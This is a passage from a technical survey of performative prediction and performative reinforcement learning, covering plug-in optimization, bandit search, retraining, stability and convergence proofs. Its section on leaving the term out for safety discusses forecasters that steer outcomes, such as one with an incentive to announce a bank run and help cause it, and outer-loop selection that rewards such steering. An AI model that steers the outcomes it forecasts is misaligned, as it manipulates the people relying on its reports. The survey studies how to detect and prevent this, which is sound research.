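Miller and colleagues avoid estimating the gradient at each step by assuming that deploying θ shifts every data point linearly, so that z = z₀ + Mθ, where z₀ comes from a fixed base distribution and M is an unknown matrix. The learner first deploys randomly chosen models and estimates M by linear regression, then deploys θ = 0 to collect examples of z₀. It can then simulate the data for any model and search for the one with the lowest simulated risk, without further deployments. When the data and the model have similar numbers of dimensions, this takes on the order of d/Δ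 samples. For d = 10 and Δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 samples, compared with a million for derivative-free methods.

In the credit-scoring simulator with weak feedback, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples, while a derivative-free method had not fully converged after a million. With very strong feedback (ε = 100), the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, but the derivative-free method never reached useful accuracy, even after extensive tuning. The simulator favours the two-stage method because its applicants shift their features by exactly the linear rule the method assumes. A real bank would also find the first stage hard to justify, since it sets people's interest rates with randomly chosen models.

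Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, study what happens when the assumed rule is wrong. The learner picks a family of candidate distribution maps, deploys a range of models, fits the family to the results and minimizes the performative risk as if the fitted map were true. The resulting model's risk exceeds the optimum by at most twice the sum of two errors. The statistical error comes from having only n observations, and for many families it shrinks roughly like 1/√n. The misspecification error, which more data cannot reduce, is the largest difference, over all models, between the true performative risk and the risk under the map that the learner would fit with unlimited data.

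In an example adapted from theirs, a forecast θ between 0 and 1 makes an event happen with probability 0.5 + 0.05θ + 0.3θ², and the loss is squared error. The learner assumes the simpler form 0.5 + βθ and tries forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1. With enough data it arrives at β = 0.275, which implies that the best forecast is 0.81. That forecast has a true performative risk of 0.200, while the optimal forecast of 1 has a risk of 0.150. Retraining converges to the stable forecast of 2/3, which is worse than both, with a risk of 0.222.

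Lin and Zrnic found the same pattern in simulations where the true response had a quadratic part that the fitted map lacked. The plug-in method's excess risk quickly levelled off above zero, while the excess risk of PerfGD and a derivative-free method fell slowly. Ordinary stochastic gradient steps soon stopped at a suboptimal value. A wrong model of the population can therefore be worth using when deployments are scarce. Lin and Zrnic warn that such a model can also be unfair, for example if it is too coarse to represent some demographic groups. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) studies plug-in optimization with several learners, where the target is a Nash equilibrium of their performative risks.

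### Searching without a model of the population

If the learner has no plausible family of maps, it can treat the problem as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses an option, sees its payoff and has to balance trying new options against using good ones. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, exploit an advantage that the learner has over an ordinary bandit player. After deploying θ, it has a whole sample from D(θ), on which it can score every other model θ′. The only thing it doesn't know about θ′ is how the data would move. If L limits how fast the loss changes with the data, then

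|PR(θ′) − Risk(θ′, D(θ))| ≤ Lε‖θ′ − θ‖.

The algorithm deploys models spread over the remaining candidates and discards any model whose lowest possible risk is higher than another model's highest possible risk.

For the coin, L = 2 and ε = 0.1. Suppose the forecaster deploys θ = 0.2 and observes enough tosses to know the distribution and calculate PR(0.2) = 0.202. On the same data, θ′ = 1 has a risk of 0.81. Deploying θ′ could lower this by at most 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, to 0.65, which is still above 0.202, so θ′ can't be optimal. From this single deployment, the same calculation rules out every model below 0.04 or above 0.44.

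This method works without convexity but needs a valid upper bound on ε. If the learner sets the bound too low, it may discard the optimum. The method can also take very many deployments. After T deployments, the guaranteed gap to the optimum shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(k + 2)), where k is at most the number of parameters and is smaller when few models are close to optimal. If k = 10, halving the guaranteed gap takes about 4,096 times as many deployments.

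### Leaving the term out for safety

Some safety researchers would prefer forecasting systems that do not steer outcomes. Treutlein and Hudson discuss an oracle AI that learns from historical data. Its forecasts cannot change those data, so during training it gains nothing by influencing outcomes. It might learn to match its forecasts to its beliefs about the world without learning to choose forecasts for their effects.

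Once people read the forecasts, however, the system's beliefs should depend on what it reports. If f(p) is again the probability that results from a report of p, a system with a stop-gradient moves its report towards f(p) while treating f(p) as fixed, so it can settle only on a self-consistent report. Treutlein and Hudson therefore say it has the two advantages of stable forecasts: its reports are honest, and it does not choose among outcomes to improve its score.

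The newspaper forecast of a bank run from Oesterheld and colleagues shows what a stop-gradient does and doesn't prevent. The probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which makes 10%, 60% and 90% self-consistent. Of all possible reports, 100% has the lowest expected squared error, 0.054, because a run then happens with probability 94.6%. The errors at 10% and 90% are both 0.09. A forecaster that minimized its error with both terms counted would therefore have a reason to announce a run and so help to cause one.

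A forecaster with a stop-gradient has no such reason. f(p) is below p between 10% and 60% and above p between 60% and 90%, so small updates move a starting report of 59% down to 10% and one of 61% up to 90%. The starting report, which may be arbitrary, therefore determines whether the bank probably survives or probably fails. The safety argument is strongest when there is only one self-consistent report and it is harmless.

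Treutlein and Hudson add two more caveats to the argument. A system might influence the world while finding a self-consistent report. A trained model may also pursue some other objective in situations unlike its training data, even if training gave it the right incentives. They consider it even safer to have the system forecast things it cannot influence.

Training has a stop-gradient if it differentiates each report's score with the observed outcome held fixed. The scoring rule alone does not create one. If developers instead treat each report as an action and reinforce the reports that scored well, as policy-gradient methods do, the gradient includes the second term again. Each report then gets credit for the outcome it helped to cause, and training favours the performatively optimal report.

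Dividing the influence among many forecasters also weakens the incentive to steer. Treutlein and Hudson analyse a simplified prediction market whose published forecast is a weighted average of the traders' reports. In equilibrium, each trader's error has an upper bound proportional to that trader's weight. Suppose traders are scored with the quadratic score, and each percentage point of published forecast moves the true probability by half a point. The bound is then 25 points for a single forecaster and a quarter of a point for a trader with 1% of the weight.

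### Selection by an outer loop

A stop-gradient applies to the updates within a training run, but developers also choose between runs. Suppose a developer trains two forecasters for the coin, gives each its own coin to influence, and keeps the one with the lower average loss. That loss is the performative risk, which depends on both how well the model predicts the coin and how it changes the coin. The developer would therefore keep the optimal model, which steers the coin and has an average loss of 0.2000, over the stable model, which has an average loss of 0.2006, even if every update in both runs ignored the second term.

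Which model has the lower loss depends on which model's data the developer uses. If both make predictions on the stable model's data, the optimal model has a loss of 0.2014 and the stable model 0.2006. Weak steering is also hard to select for, because with separate coins, each model would need roughly a million tosses before the difference in average loss exceeded twice its standard error.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether this kind of selection brings steering back. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in the data. They call an incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if the learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training, and "revealed" if it would.

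The outer loop in most of their experiments was population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and then slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. The copies include the learned parameters, so selection acts directly on behaviour.

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers, both with mean zero, so predicting 0 for each minimizes the expected error in the current round. If its prediction for one number exceeds 0.5, the other number has no variance in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes the other number's variance from the next round's error. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent almost never exploited this, but population-based training with large populations often did.

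The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Defecting raises the current reward by ½ but lowers the next reward by 1. The agents had a discount factor of 0, so their updates counted only the current reward and should have led them to defect. Agents trained without an outer loop did defect, but many learned to cooperate under population-based training. The effect was stronger with larger populations (the experiments used 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and more frequent selection.

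Cooperation appeared even when selection took place after every round, so a longer time horizon cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also exploits a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round as well, so it tends to have a higher reward now. They tested the two mechanisms separately:

- **Longer horizon.** They replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized the total reward over several rounds. Cooperation appeared only when the loop covered more than one round.
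- **Correlation.** They removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, again with a discount factor of 0. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time. This required a special starting condition, without which it always learned to defect.

The third experiment simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased a user's interest in that topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks, and the experiment compared 20 trials with population-based training against 20 without it. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and interests changed more overall. At the same level of accuracy, recommenders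 trained this way caused more change than the others when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below 60%.

The simulation had shifts built in, so it shows only that selection can amplify them, and the size of the effect depends on assumed rates of change. The learners were far smaller than current language models, and the prisoner's dilemma agent had a single parameter. Ordinary hyperparameter search has less direct control than population-based training because it trains each model from scratch with chosen settings instead of copying learned parameters. Treutlein and Hudson argue that it could still favour learning algorithms that steer outcomes if it scores each algorithm by its total loss over a period in which its forecasts affect those outcomes. Krueger and colleagues did not test that case.

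Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. The benefit of changing the data then goes to the next learner, so selection no longer rewards the learner that made the change. In the coin example, if each model made predictions on the other's data, the stable model would have the lower loss, 0.1994 against 0.2014. Context swapping brought steering close to the baseline in the first two tests, though with ten learners and selection after every round, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

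The method did not work in the news simulation. The copies became less alike as their users changed, and Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable because the best recommendations may then differ from copy to copy. Outside a simulation, a developer would also need several populations that respond alike and do not influence one another. A platform might find these in separate regional markets, but a newspaper that forecasts a run on a particular bank can observe only that bank.

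## Performative reinforcement learning

When a company deploys more cautious driverless cars, pedestrians may start stepping out in front of them. The same driving decisions then have different consequences, so the policy that was best before may no longer be best. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends performative prediction to policies, with autonomous vehicles and recommender systems as examples. It replaces the distribution D(θ) with the induced environment M(π), the Markov decision process that results once policy π is in use. The rewards r_π and transition probabilities P_π depend on π, while the states, actions, starting distribution and discount factor γ do not.

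One policy can act in an environment that another has induced, much as one model can make predictions on another's data. Let V(π′, M(π)) be the expected discounted reward of π′ in M(π). Then:

- π is performatively stable if V(π, M(π)) ≥ V(π′, M(π)) for every policy π′.
- π is performatively optimal if V(π, M(π)) ≥ V(π′, M(π′)) for every policy π′.

Mandal and colleagues show with a single state and two actions, a and b, that the two can differ. If the policy plays a with probability θ, then a earns ½ − εθ and b earns ½ + εθ, for some positive ε below ¼. Whenever θ is positive, b earns more, so the best response is always to play b. If the policy always plays b, both actions earn ½ and no other policy does better. Always playing b is therefore the only stable policy, and it earns ½ per step. A policy that plays a with probability θ earns

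θ(½ − εθ) + (1 − θ)(½ + εθ) = ½ + εθ − 2εθ²

per step, which is highest at θ = ¼, where it equals ½ + ε/8. Playing a some of the time raises the reward for b. With ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the optimal policy earns 5.25 in total and the stable one 5. Retraining would abandon the optimal policy at once, because in its environment b earns 0.55 and a only 0.45.

### From policies to frequencies

The proof that retraining converges in performative prediction does not carry over to policies. It requires the loss to be convex in the model, but the value of a policy is generally not concave in its action probabilities, even in a fixed environment.

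Suppose going left and going right are equally good. One optimal policy goes left but would take bad actions on the right, which it never reaches. Another does the reverse. A policy that chooses between the two at random in every state will sometimes take a bad action, so it is not optimal. The set of best responses is therefore not convex, and Kakutani's theorem, which was used to show that stable models exist, does not apply directly.

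Mandal and colleagues get round this by describing a policy through its occupancy measure, which counts how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

d(s, a) = Σₖ γᵏ Pr(state s and action a at step k).

These frequencies add up to 1/(1 − γ), and the policy's value is Σ d(s, a) r(s, a), which is linear in d. Dividing d(s, a) by the total frequency of state s gives back the probability of action a there. A set of non-negative frequencies is achievable if it satisfies one equation for each state s:

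Σₐ d(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ d(s′, a) P(s | s′, a),

where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s and the last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a. The equation says that visits to s come either from starting there or from moving there. Finding the best policy for a fixed environment is now a linear program, the maximization of a linear function under linear constraints. Its solutions form a convex set, so Kakutani's theorem applies again. A stable set of frequencies exists if the rewards and transition probabilities have finite sensitivities ε_r and ε_p, which limit how far each can move per unit change in d.

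The transition probabilities appear in the constraints, so a change in the environment can change which frequencies are achievable. Suppose a robot starts in one room and tries to move to a second, where it then stays, and let γ = 0.9. If every attempt succeeds, it can achieve a frequency of 1 in the first room and 9 in the second. If people react by getting in its way, so that only half its attempts succeed, its frequency in the first room is at least about 1.82, and it can no longer achieve the earlier frequencies. The earlier proof has a step that compares the two refits on the same data. That step works in prediction because the same models are available whatever happens to the data, but it fails here because the best frequencies for one environment may be impossible in the next.

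### Convergence with a penalty

A linear program also has no curvature to keep successive solutions close together. Mandal and colleagues add some by subtracting (λ/2)Σ d(s, a)² from the total reward, which favours policies that spread their visits over many states and actions. With S states, they prove that retraining on this penalized objective converges to a stable solution if

q = 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (λ(1 − γ)⁴)

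is below 1. The ratio q does the work that ρ does in prediction, since each round multiplies the distance to the stable frequencies by at most q. With q = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, 22 rounds are enough to come within 0.1 of them.

The proof avoids the moving constraints by turning to the dual problem, which has one number h(s) for each state instead of one frequency for each state and action. One can think of h(s) as the price of a visit to s. Prices can be any real numbers, whatever the transition probabilities are, so the set of available solutions no longer changes from round to round. The argument then resembles the one for prediction:

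1. The dual objective is strongly convex, with a curvature of at least A(1 − γ)²/λ, where A is the number of actions.
2. A change in the environment changes the gradient at the best prices by a limited amount. This holds only because the best prices cannot be very large: their norm is at most 3S/(1 − γ)².
3. The best prices therefore move by at most a constant times the change in d. Both the curvature and the change in the gradient contain a factor 1/λ, which cancels.
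4. Wherever a frequency is positive, it equals [r(s, a) − h(s) + γ Σ h(s′)P(s′ | s, a)]/λ. The division by λ shrinks the movement of the frequencies, so a large enough λ makes each round a contraction.

The required penalty can be far larger than the total reward. With ten states, four actions, γ = 0.9, fixed transition probabilities and a reward sensitivity of only 0.01, the theorem requires a λ of about 76,000. The frequencies add up to 10 over 40 state-action pairs, so the sum of their squares is at least 2.5 and the penalty is at least 95,000. If rewards are at most 1, the total reward is at most 10. The penalized objective then hardly distinguishes good actions from bad ones, and the solution is close to whichever policy spreads its visits most evenly.

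Mandal and colleagues also bound the loss in reward. The sum of squared frequencies is at most 1/(1 − γ)², so a penalty with weight λ can lower the reward by at most λ/(2(1 − γ)²) compared with the best policy in the same environment. With the smallest λ that the theorem allows, this bound is on the order of S^(3/2)(ε_r + Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁶. They also bound the gap to the performatively optimal policy, and this second bound grows with the two-thirds power of the larger sensitivity when that sensitivity is small. Both bounds tend to zero as the environment stops responding, but they are very large unless it responds very weakly. In the example with ten states, even without the constant factor, the first bound falls below the maximum reward of 10 only when ε_r is below about three ten-millionths. Mandal and colleagues expect a more careful analysis to improve both bounds.

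They prove similar results for a learner that takes one gradient step per round and then moves to the nearest achievable frequencies, and for one that has only finitely many recorded runs. The second learner has data only from the parts of the new environment that its deployed policy visits, so its guarantee requires that policy to visit, often enough, everything that the best policy for the new environment would visit.

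### Retraining in a grid world

Mandal and colleagues tested retraining in a small grid world, where an actor has to reach a goal worth 1 point. The actor loses 0.01 points in most cells, 0.02 in some, and 0.5 in a few hazardous ones. The learner, called the principal, chooses the direction of each move. A group of followers can override it by majority vote, but each follower that intervenes loses 0.05 points. Each follower plans with its own inaccurate map, so it may intervene when it should not. To make each map, the experimenters redrew the type of every cell except the start and goal with probability 0.3.

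The followers respond to the principal's policy, so they are part of the principal's environment. Together they act as a second agent that chooses each response with probability proportional to exp(β × the response's average estimated value). A higher β makes them react more abruptly. At β = 10, a response worth 0.1 more than another is 2.7 times as likely, and at β = 200 it is almost certain to be chosen over the other.

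With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, retraining converged when the followers responded smoothly, but not when β was 200. With β fixed at 10, it converged only if λ was large enough, and larger values made it converge faster. Gradient updates converged with small steps but diverged with large ones. When the principal learned from sampled runs, more runs per round brought it closer to the stable policy.

The experiments follow the pattern the theorem predicts, but under far less restrictive conditions than it requires. At γ = 0.9, the theorem allows λ = 1 only if the reward sensitivity is below about four millionths, even for an environment with a single state. The experiments do not show how much reward the principal gives up by settling for a stable policy.

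### Aiming for the optimal policy

Later extensions of retraining still aimed for stability. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) mentions one by Mandal and Radanovic for linear Markov decision processes. These can have very many states because their rewards and transitions are linear in a smaller set of features. Another extension, by Pollatos and colleagues, finds stable policies even when part of the data is corrupted.

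Methods that seek a stable policy ignore steering, which for a policy means earning more by changing the environment. In the one-state example, both actions earn ½ in the environment the stable policy produces, so moving from that policy to the optimal one gains nothing from learning. The whole gain of ε/8 per step comes from steering.

Chen and Huang account for steering by estimating the full gradient with a derivative-free method. The method compares pairs of policies slightly to either side of the current one, each in the environment it produces. It then moves the current policy part of the way towards one that, in each state, gives most of the probability to the action with the highest estimated gradient. Every action keeps a minimum probability, because the gradient can become infinite as a probability approaches zero.

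The method finds a policy where the full gradient offers no improvement, but such a point need not be optimal. Chen and Huang prove that it is under four conditions:

- The rewards and transition probabilities have limited sensitivity to the policy.
- Their derivatives also change at a limited rate.
- Every policy spends at least some minimum share of its time in every state. This holds if any state can be the starting state, and fails if a policy can avoid some state altogether.
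- The learner adds a bonus of −λ log π(a|s) for each action it takes, which rewards randomness, and λ is large compared with the environment's response.

If the transition probabilities respond too strongly, there may be no λ large enough, because the term that measures their effect also grows with λ. The resulting policy is also optimal only for the objective that includes the bonus. In Chen and Huang's simulation, though, the method converged to better policies than retraining with or without the bonus. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of policy evaluations grows with the inverse fourth power of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. Each evaluation requires deploying a slightly different policy and waiting for the environment to respond, which is much harder on real streets than in a simulator.

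Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, calculate the gradient instead. An ordinary policy gradient makes actions more likely if they led to higher rewards than expected. When the environment depends on the policy, the gradient has two further terms:

- the average change in the rewards themselves, ∇r_π(s, a);
- the average of γV(s′)∇log P_π(s′ | s, a), which favours changes that make valuable next states s′ more likely, where V(s′) is the policy's value from s′ onwards.

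In the one-state example, the slope of the reward per step with respect to θ is ε − 4εθ, the sum of an ordinary part, −2εθ, and a part from the shift in rewards, ε(1 − 2θ). At the stable policy, θ = 0, the ordinary part is zero but the sum is ε, so the learner moves away. At θ = ¼ the two parts are −ε/2 and ε/2, which cancel, so the learner stops.

Basu and colleagues' theorem, as printed, weights the transition term by the advantage of the current action, or how much better the action is than the policy's average. This weight doesn't depend on the next state, and ∇log P_π averages to zero over next states, so the term would vanish. Their algorithm avoids this problem because it uses the rewards that followed in each run, which depend on the next state.

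To use the formula, the learner must already know how its environment responds. As in prediction, data from a single policy do not reveal this. Chen and Huang's method does not need this knowledge, but it requires more deployments.

The paper's abstract claims convergence to performatively optimal policies, but its theorems allow a gap from the optimum. They assume softmax policies, and rewards and transitions that respond smoothly to the policy. Let L_r and L_P be upper bounds on how fast the rewards and transition probabilities change with the policy. When rewards lie between −1 and 1, a policy at which the full gradient is zero can fall short of the optimum by up to (1 + C)(L_r + L_P)/(1 − γ)². C is at least 1 and measures how much more often the optimal policy visits some states and actions than the current one does. At γ = 0.9 this bound is at least 200(L_r + L_P). The values of two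 policies cannot differ by more than 20, so the bound is informative only if the environment responds weakly to the policy. For a more specific family of environments, the remaining gap is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is half the largest possible difference.

The policy-gradient method did much better in experiments than its guarantee. Basu and colleagues ran it 20 times in a grid world, for 1,000 rounds each time. It reached an average value of about 18, or 11 when a bonus for randomness was added, while retraining on sampled runs stayed near 0. A variant of retraining that also used data from earlier deployments did not improve notably either. At the end, the policy-gradient method was still changing its policy, while retraining had settled almost completely.

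### Local and global stability

Retraining and both gradient methods assume that the environment responds smoothly. Other agents often don't respond smoothly, since a small change in one player's strategy can make an opponent switch to a completely different one. In prediction, an institution could avoid the smoothness assumption by drawing its model at random from a stable mixture. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) examines whether the same approach works for policies. The learner draws a policy π from a mixture at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn.

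The direct counterpart of a stable mixture is global stability. The global gap of a mixture is the most that any fixed rival π′ would gain on average by acting in the environments that the mixture's policies induce. A standard identity divides this gain among the states. If Δ(s) is the gain from letting π′ choose one action in state s and returning to π afterwards, then

V(π′, M(π)) − V(π, M(π)) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_s d′(s) Δ(s),

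where d′(s) is the discounted share of time that the rival spends in s. The local gap replaces d′(s) with the share of time that the deployed policy π itself spends in s. For a single policy, a local gap of zero means that no small change to the policy would improve it, to first order, in its own environment.

Local stability does not rule out improvements that require several changes at once. Suppose a policy never enters a certain room, and would ignore the treasure there if it did. Entering the room gains nothing if the policy still ignores the treasure. Changing only what it would do in the room gains nothing either, because it never goes there. The policy can therefore be locally stable even though making both changes would increase its reward.

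Mandal proves that a simple algorithm reaches local stability in any environment, however abruptly it responds. The algorithm is a version of Hedge, a no-regret method that multiplies the probability of each option by an exponential function of its payoff. It runs one copy in each state:

πₜ₊₁(a|s) ∝ πₜ(a|s) exp(η wₜ(s) Qₜ(s, a)).

Here Qₜ(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following πₜ, wₜ(s) is the share of time that πₜ spends in s, and η is the step size. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the uniform mixture of the first T policies has a local gap of at most

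(1/(1 − γ)²) √(S ln A / (2T)).

The proof applies Hedge's regret bound in each state and adds up the results. As with stable mixtures in prediction, the bound holds even against an adversary, so it holds however the environment produces the next round's values. But a small guaranteed gap requires many deployments. With ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9, it takes about 69,000 rounds to bring the guaranteed gap down to 1, a tenth of the largest possible value. If the learner has to estimate Qₜ from samples, it must also be able to start runs of the current environment from states and actions of its choice, which is possible in a simulator but not on a city's streets.

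### The survival chain

Global stability can be impossible, even for mixtures. Mandal's example is a chain of H stages with two actions at each. The acknowledgements credit the language model Fable 5 with generating it. One action is safe and always leads to the next stage. The other fails with probability f, and no reward is possible after a failure. An agent that survives every stage then receives a reward of 1 per step forever. In version A of the chain, action 1 is safe at every stage, and in version B, action 2 is. The environment always responds with the version in which the deployed policy is less likely to survive.

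An equal mixture of two policies can have a local gap arbitrarily close to zero. One policy plays action 1 slightly more than half the time, and the environment responds with version B. The other plays it slightly less than half the time, and the environment responds with version A. At any one stage, each action is therefore safe half the time, and switching to either one at that stage alone gains almost nothing.

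A rival that always plays action 1 does much better. In version A it survives every stage, and in version B it probably fails, but it gains more from the first case than it loses in the second. The same reasoning rules out every other mixture:

1. Consider two rivals, one that always plays action 1 and one that always plays action 2. In either version, one of them survives for certain and the other with probability (1 − f)^H, so their average is (1 + (1 − f)^H)/2.
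2. Any deployed policy faces the version that is worse for it, and there it survives with probability at most (1 − f/2)^H. Playing both actions equally often at every stage achieves this.
3. On average over the mixture, at least one of the two rivals therefore beats the deployed policies by the difference between these numbers.

With f = 0.2, the survival probabilities are:

| Stages | Best deployed policy | Average of the two rivals | Difference |
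|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.820 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.664 | 0.073 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.554 | 0.205 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.506 | 0.384 |

The global gap is the difference multiplied by γ^H/(1 − γ), the value of surviving. With a single stage the difference is zero, because a rival has no later choices to coordinate with the first.

Randomizing was enough in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* because the losses were convex. In the survival chain, the value is a product of H probabilities, one per stage, and is not concave in the policy.

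Occupancy measures solve this problem as long as the transition probabilities stay fixed. The achievable frequencies are then the same in every round and the value is linear in them, so the theorem from prediction applies, however abruptly the rewards respond. When the transitions respond too, the same rival's frequencies change between rounds, and it may visit a state most often when its actions there are good. In the chain, for example, the rival that always plays action 1 reaches the late stages mostly in version A, where action 1 is safe. Hedge limits the rival's total gain in each state when gains are weighted by the learner's visits, but not when they are weighted by the rival's.

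The same separation appears in an ordinary game whose rules never change. Mandal lets a second player choose which action is safe and earn 1 whenever the first player doesn't. Suppose the first player chooses between its actions at random, while the second makes action 1 safe throughout half the episodes and action 2 safe throughout the other half. The local gap is zero for both players. But with two or more stages, the first player has a positive global gap because it could gain by always playing the same action.

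### Transitions that move only a little

Global stability is approximately achievable if the transition probabilities stay close to some fixed reference, even if they jump about within that range. For each state and action, add up the absolute differences between the actual and reference probabilities of all next states, and let ξ be the largest total that any policy can produce. Mandal shows that Hedge without the weights wₜ(s) then gives a mixture with a global gap of at most

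(1/(1 − γ)²) √(ln A / (2T)) + γξ/(1 − γ)³.

The proof replaces the shares of time the rival spends in each state, which change between rounds, with the shares it would have under the reference probabilities. Those shares are the same in every round, so the regret bounds for the separate states can be averaged with fixed weights. The second term accounts for the error from this replacement and does not shrink with more rounds. The rewards may depend on the policy in any way. If nothing else depends on it, ξ is zero and the whole gap tends to zero.

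The second term is large unless the range is very small. At γ = 0.9 it is 900ξ, and no gap can exceed 10. With ξ = 0.01, a policy can shift at most half a percentage point of probability away from the reference, yet this term already allows a gap of 9. The survival chain shows that some gap can be unavoidable, but the gap there is much smaller. With the same γ and ξ and a chain of 20 stages, every mixture has a gap of at least about 0.005.

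Mandal also proves a lower bound proportional to ξ, like the floor in the guarantee, and concludes that the floor is unavoidable when the learner sees only sampled runs. The proof uses an example with K starting actions, all but one of which lead to success with probability ½. The remaining action, which is hidden from the learner, is slightly better than the others when the policy plays it less than half the time and slightly worse otherwise. For at least one choice of the hidden action, any algorithm has an expected gap of at least γξ/(8(1 − γ)), but this bound applies only if the algorithm has seen at most K/(24ξ²) runs. With 20 actions and ξ = 0.01, the gap is at least about 0.011 for up to 8,333 runs.

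With more data, the weighted version of Hedge drives the global gap to zero in this example as well. The choice of action matters only in the first state, where every policy spends the same share of its time, so local and global stability coincide. The survival chain's lower bound holds however much data the learner has, but for a fixed number of stages and small ξ it shrinks with the square of ξ. The exact size of the permanent floor, between that bound and 900ξ, remains open.

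## Environments that respond to a policy rather than to actions

In Mandal's survival chain, the environment responds to the probabilities with which a policy chooses its actions, before the agent has taken any. An ordinary Markov decision process does not allow this, because its rewards and next states depend only on the current state and the action taken. A policy can affect what an agent experiences through three channels:

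- The policy determines which states the agent visits. A driverless car that always takes the motorway never sees village streets.
- The agent's past actions change its surroundings. Pedestrians who have often seen the car give way become more willing to step out in front of it.
- Other people or systems respond to the policy itself, because they can predict, inspect or copy it. Pedestrians may step out in front of a new car on its first day because they have read that it always brakes.

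If a policy affects only which states the agent visits, the induced environment M(π) is the same for every policy. The stable policies are then the optimal ones, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Ordinary methods can also handle the effects of past actions if the state records them. This does not work when the environment responds to the policy itself, because that response need not depend on anything the agent has done.

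*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues) describes an experiment that would miss an environment's response to a policy. Each day, an autonomous car chooses at random between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way. Careful days bring fewer accidents and slightly longer trips, so careful driving looks better in the data. But if the manufacturer then makes every car drive carefully, other drivers who know this cut in more often. Trips become much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

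### Treating whole models as actions

Perdomo and colleagues note that any performative prediction problem can be recast as a reinforcement learning or bandit problem. Each model becomes an action whose reward is the negative of the model's performative risk. The dependence on the model disappears because the population now responds to the action itself. Methods that explore can then search for the performative optimum, whereas retraining only exploits data already collected.

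A drawback of standard bandit methods is that they use only the reward and ignore the other information in each sample, which Jagadeesan and colleagues exploit. Their example is a population that does not respond to the deployed model at all. One large sample is then enough to evaluate every model, but a standard bandit method would still deploy models from all over the permitted range. In this case, their bound on the total excess risk over T deployments grows like √T, while the standard bound grows like T^((k + 1)/(k + 2)), where k measures the dimension of the problem. For a million deployments and k = 10, the bounds are 1,000 and about 316,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

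Recasting whole policies as actions also gives the learner far more to evaluate. In an environment with ten states and four actions, a learner that values each action in each state needs 40 numbers. If it treats each policy as an action, it has more than a million to compare, not counting policies that randomize.

### Populations with a memory

The distribution map has no memory, so it cannot describe people who adjust gradually. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace it with a transition map, Tr, which also takes the previous distribution into account:

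dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ).

For example, a fraction δ of the population might respond to the new model in each round, so that Tr(d; θ) = (1 − δ)d + δD(θ). If the institution keeps using θ, the data approach D(θ). With δ = 0.3, about 8% of the initial difference from D(θ) remains after seven rounds. Memory slows the response here but does not change which models are stable.

In general, a stable pair consists of a model and a distribution such that the model is the best one for the distribution, and the distribution stays the same while the model is in use. Brown and colleagues assume that the next distribution moves by at most ε per unit change in the model, plus ε per unit change in the previous distribution. If ε is below 1, the data settle at a long-run distribution for each model. They prove that retraining in every round converges to a stable pair if

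ε(1 + β/m) < 1.

This condition is stricter than ρ < 1 because memory amplifies the response. Suppose two models are a distance r apart and their long-run distributions are a distance w apart. Deploying the same model again leaves its long-run distribution unchanged, so w ≤ εw + εr, which gives w ≤ εr/(1 − ε). The sensitivity of the long-run response can therefore be as high as ε/(1 − ε). Replacing ε with ε/(1 − ε) in the old condition gives the new one.

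Suppose the next outcome is 1 + 0.6y + 0.6θ, where y is the previous outcome and θ is the forecast, and the loss is squared error. Each refit sets θ equal to the latest outcome, so the next outcome is 1 + 1.2θ and the forecasts grow without limit. If the outcome had no memory and were just 1 + 0.6θ, the forecasts would settle at 2.5. With memory, the forecasts still grow without limit if the learner waits for the outcome to settle before each refit, because the long-run outcome is 2.5 + 1.5θ.

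Waiting between updates can reduce the number of refits in other cases too. Brown and colleagues divided the applicants in the credit-scoring simulator into three groups, one responding to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. At the two lower sensitivities they tested, retraining every third round needed fewer refits than retraining every round, but it always took more rounds. Over the first ten rounds at ε = 25, the group that responded fastest received about 2% more favourable predictions than the slowest under either schedule.

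Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, make the same change for policies. The rewards and transition probabilities in each round depend on the deployed policy and on the previous round's rewards and transition probabilities, as when a platform's users slowly adapt to its policy. Under their sensitivity conditions, the environment approaches a limit if the same policy stays in place. A policy is stable if it is a best response to the limit environment it produces.

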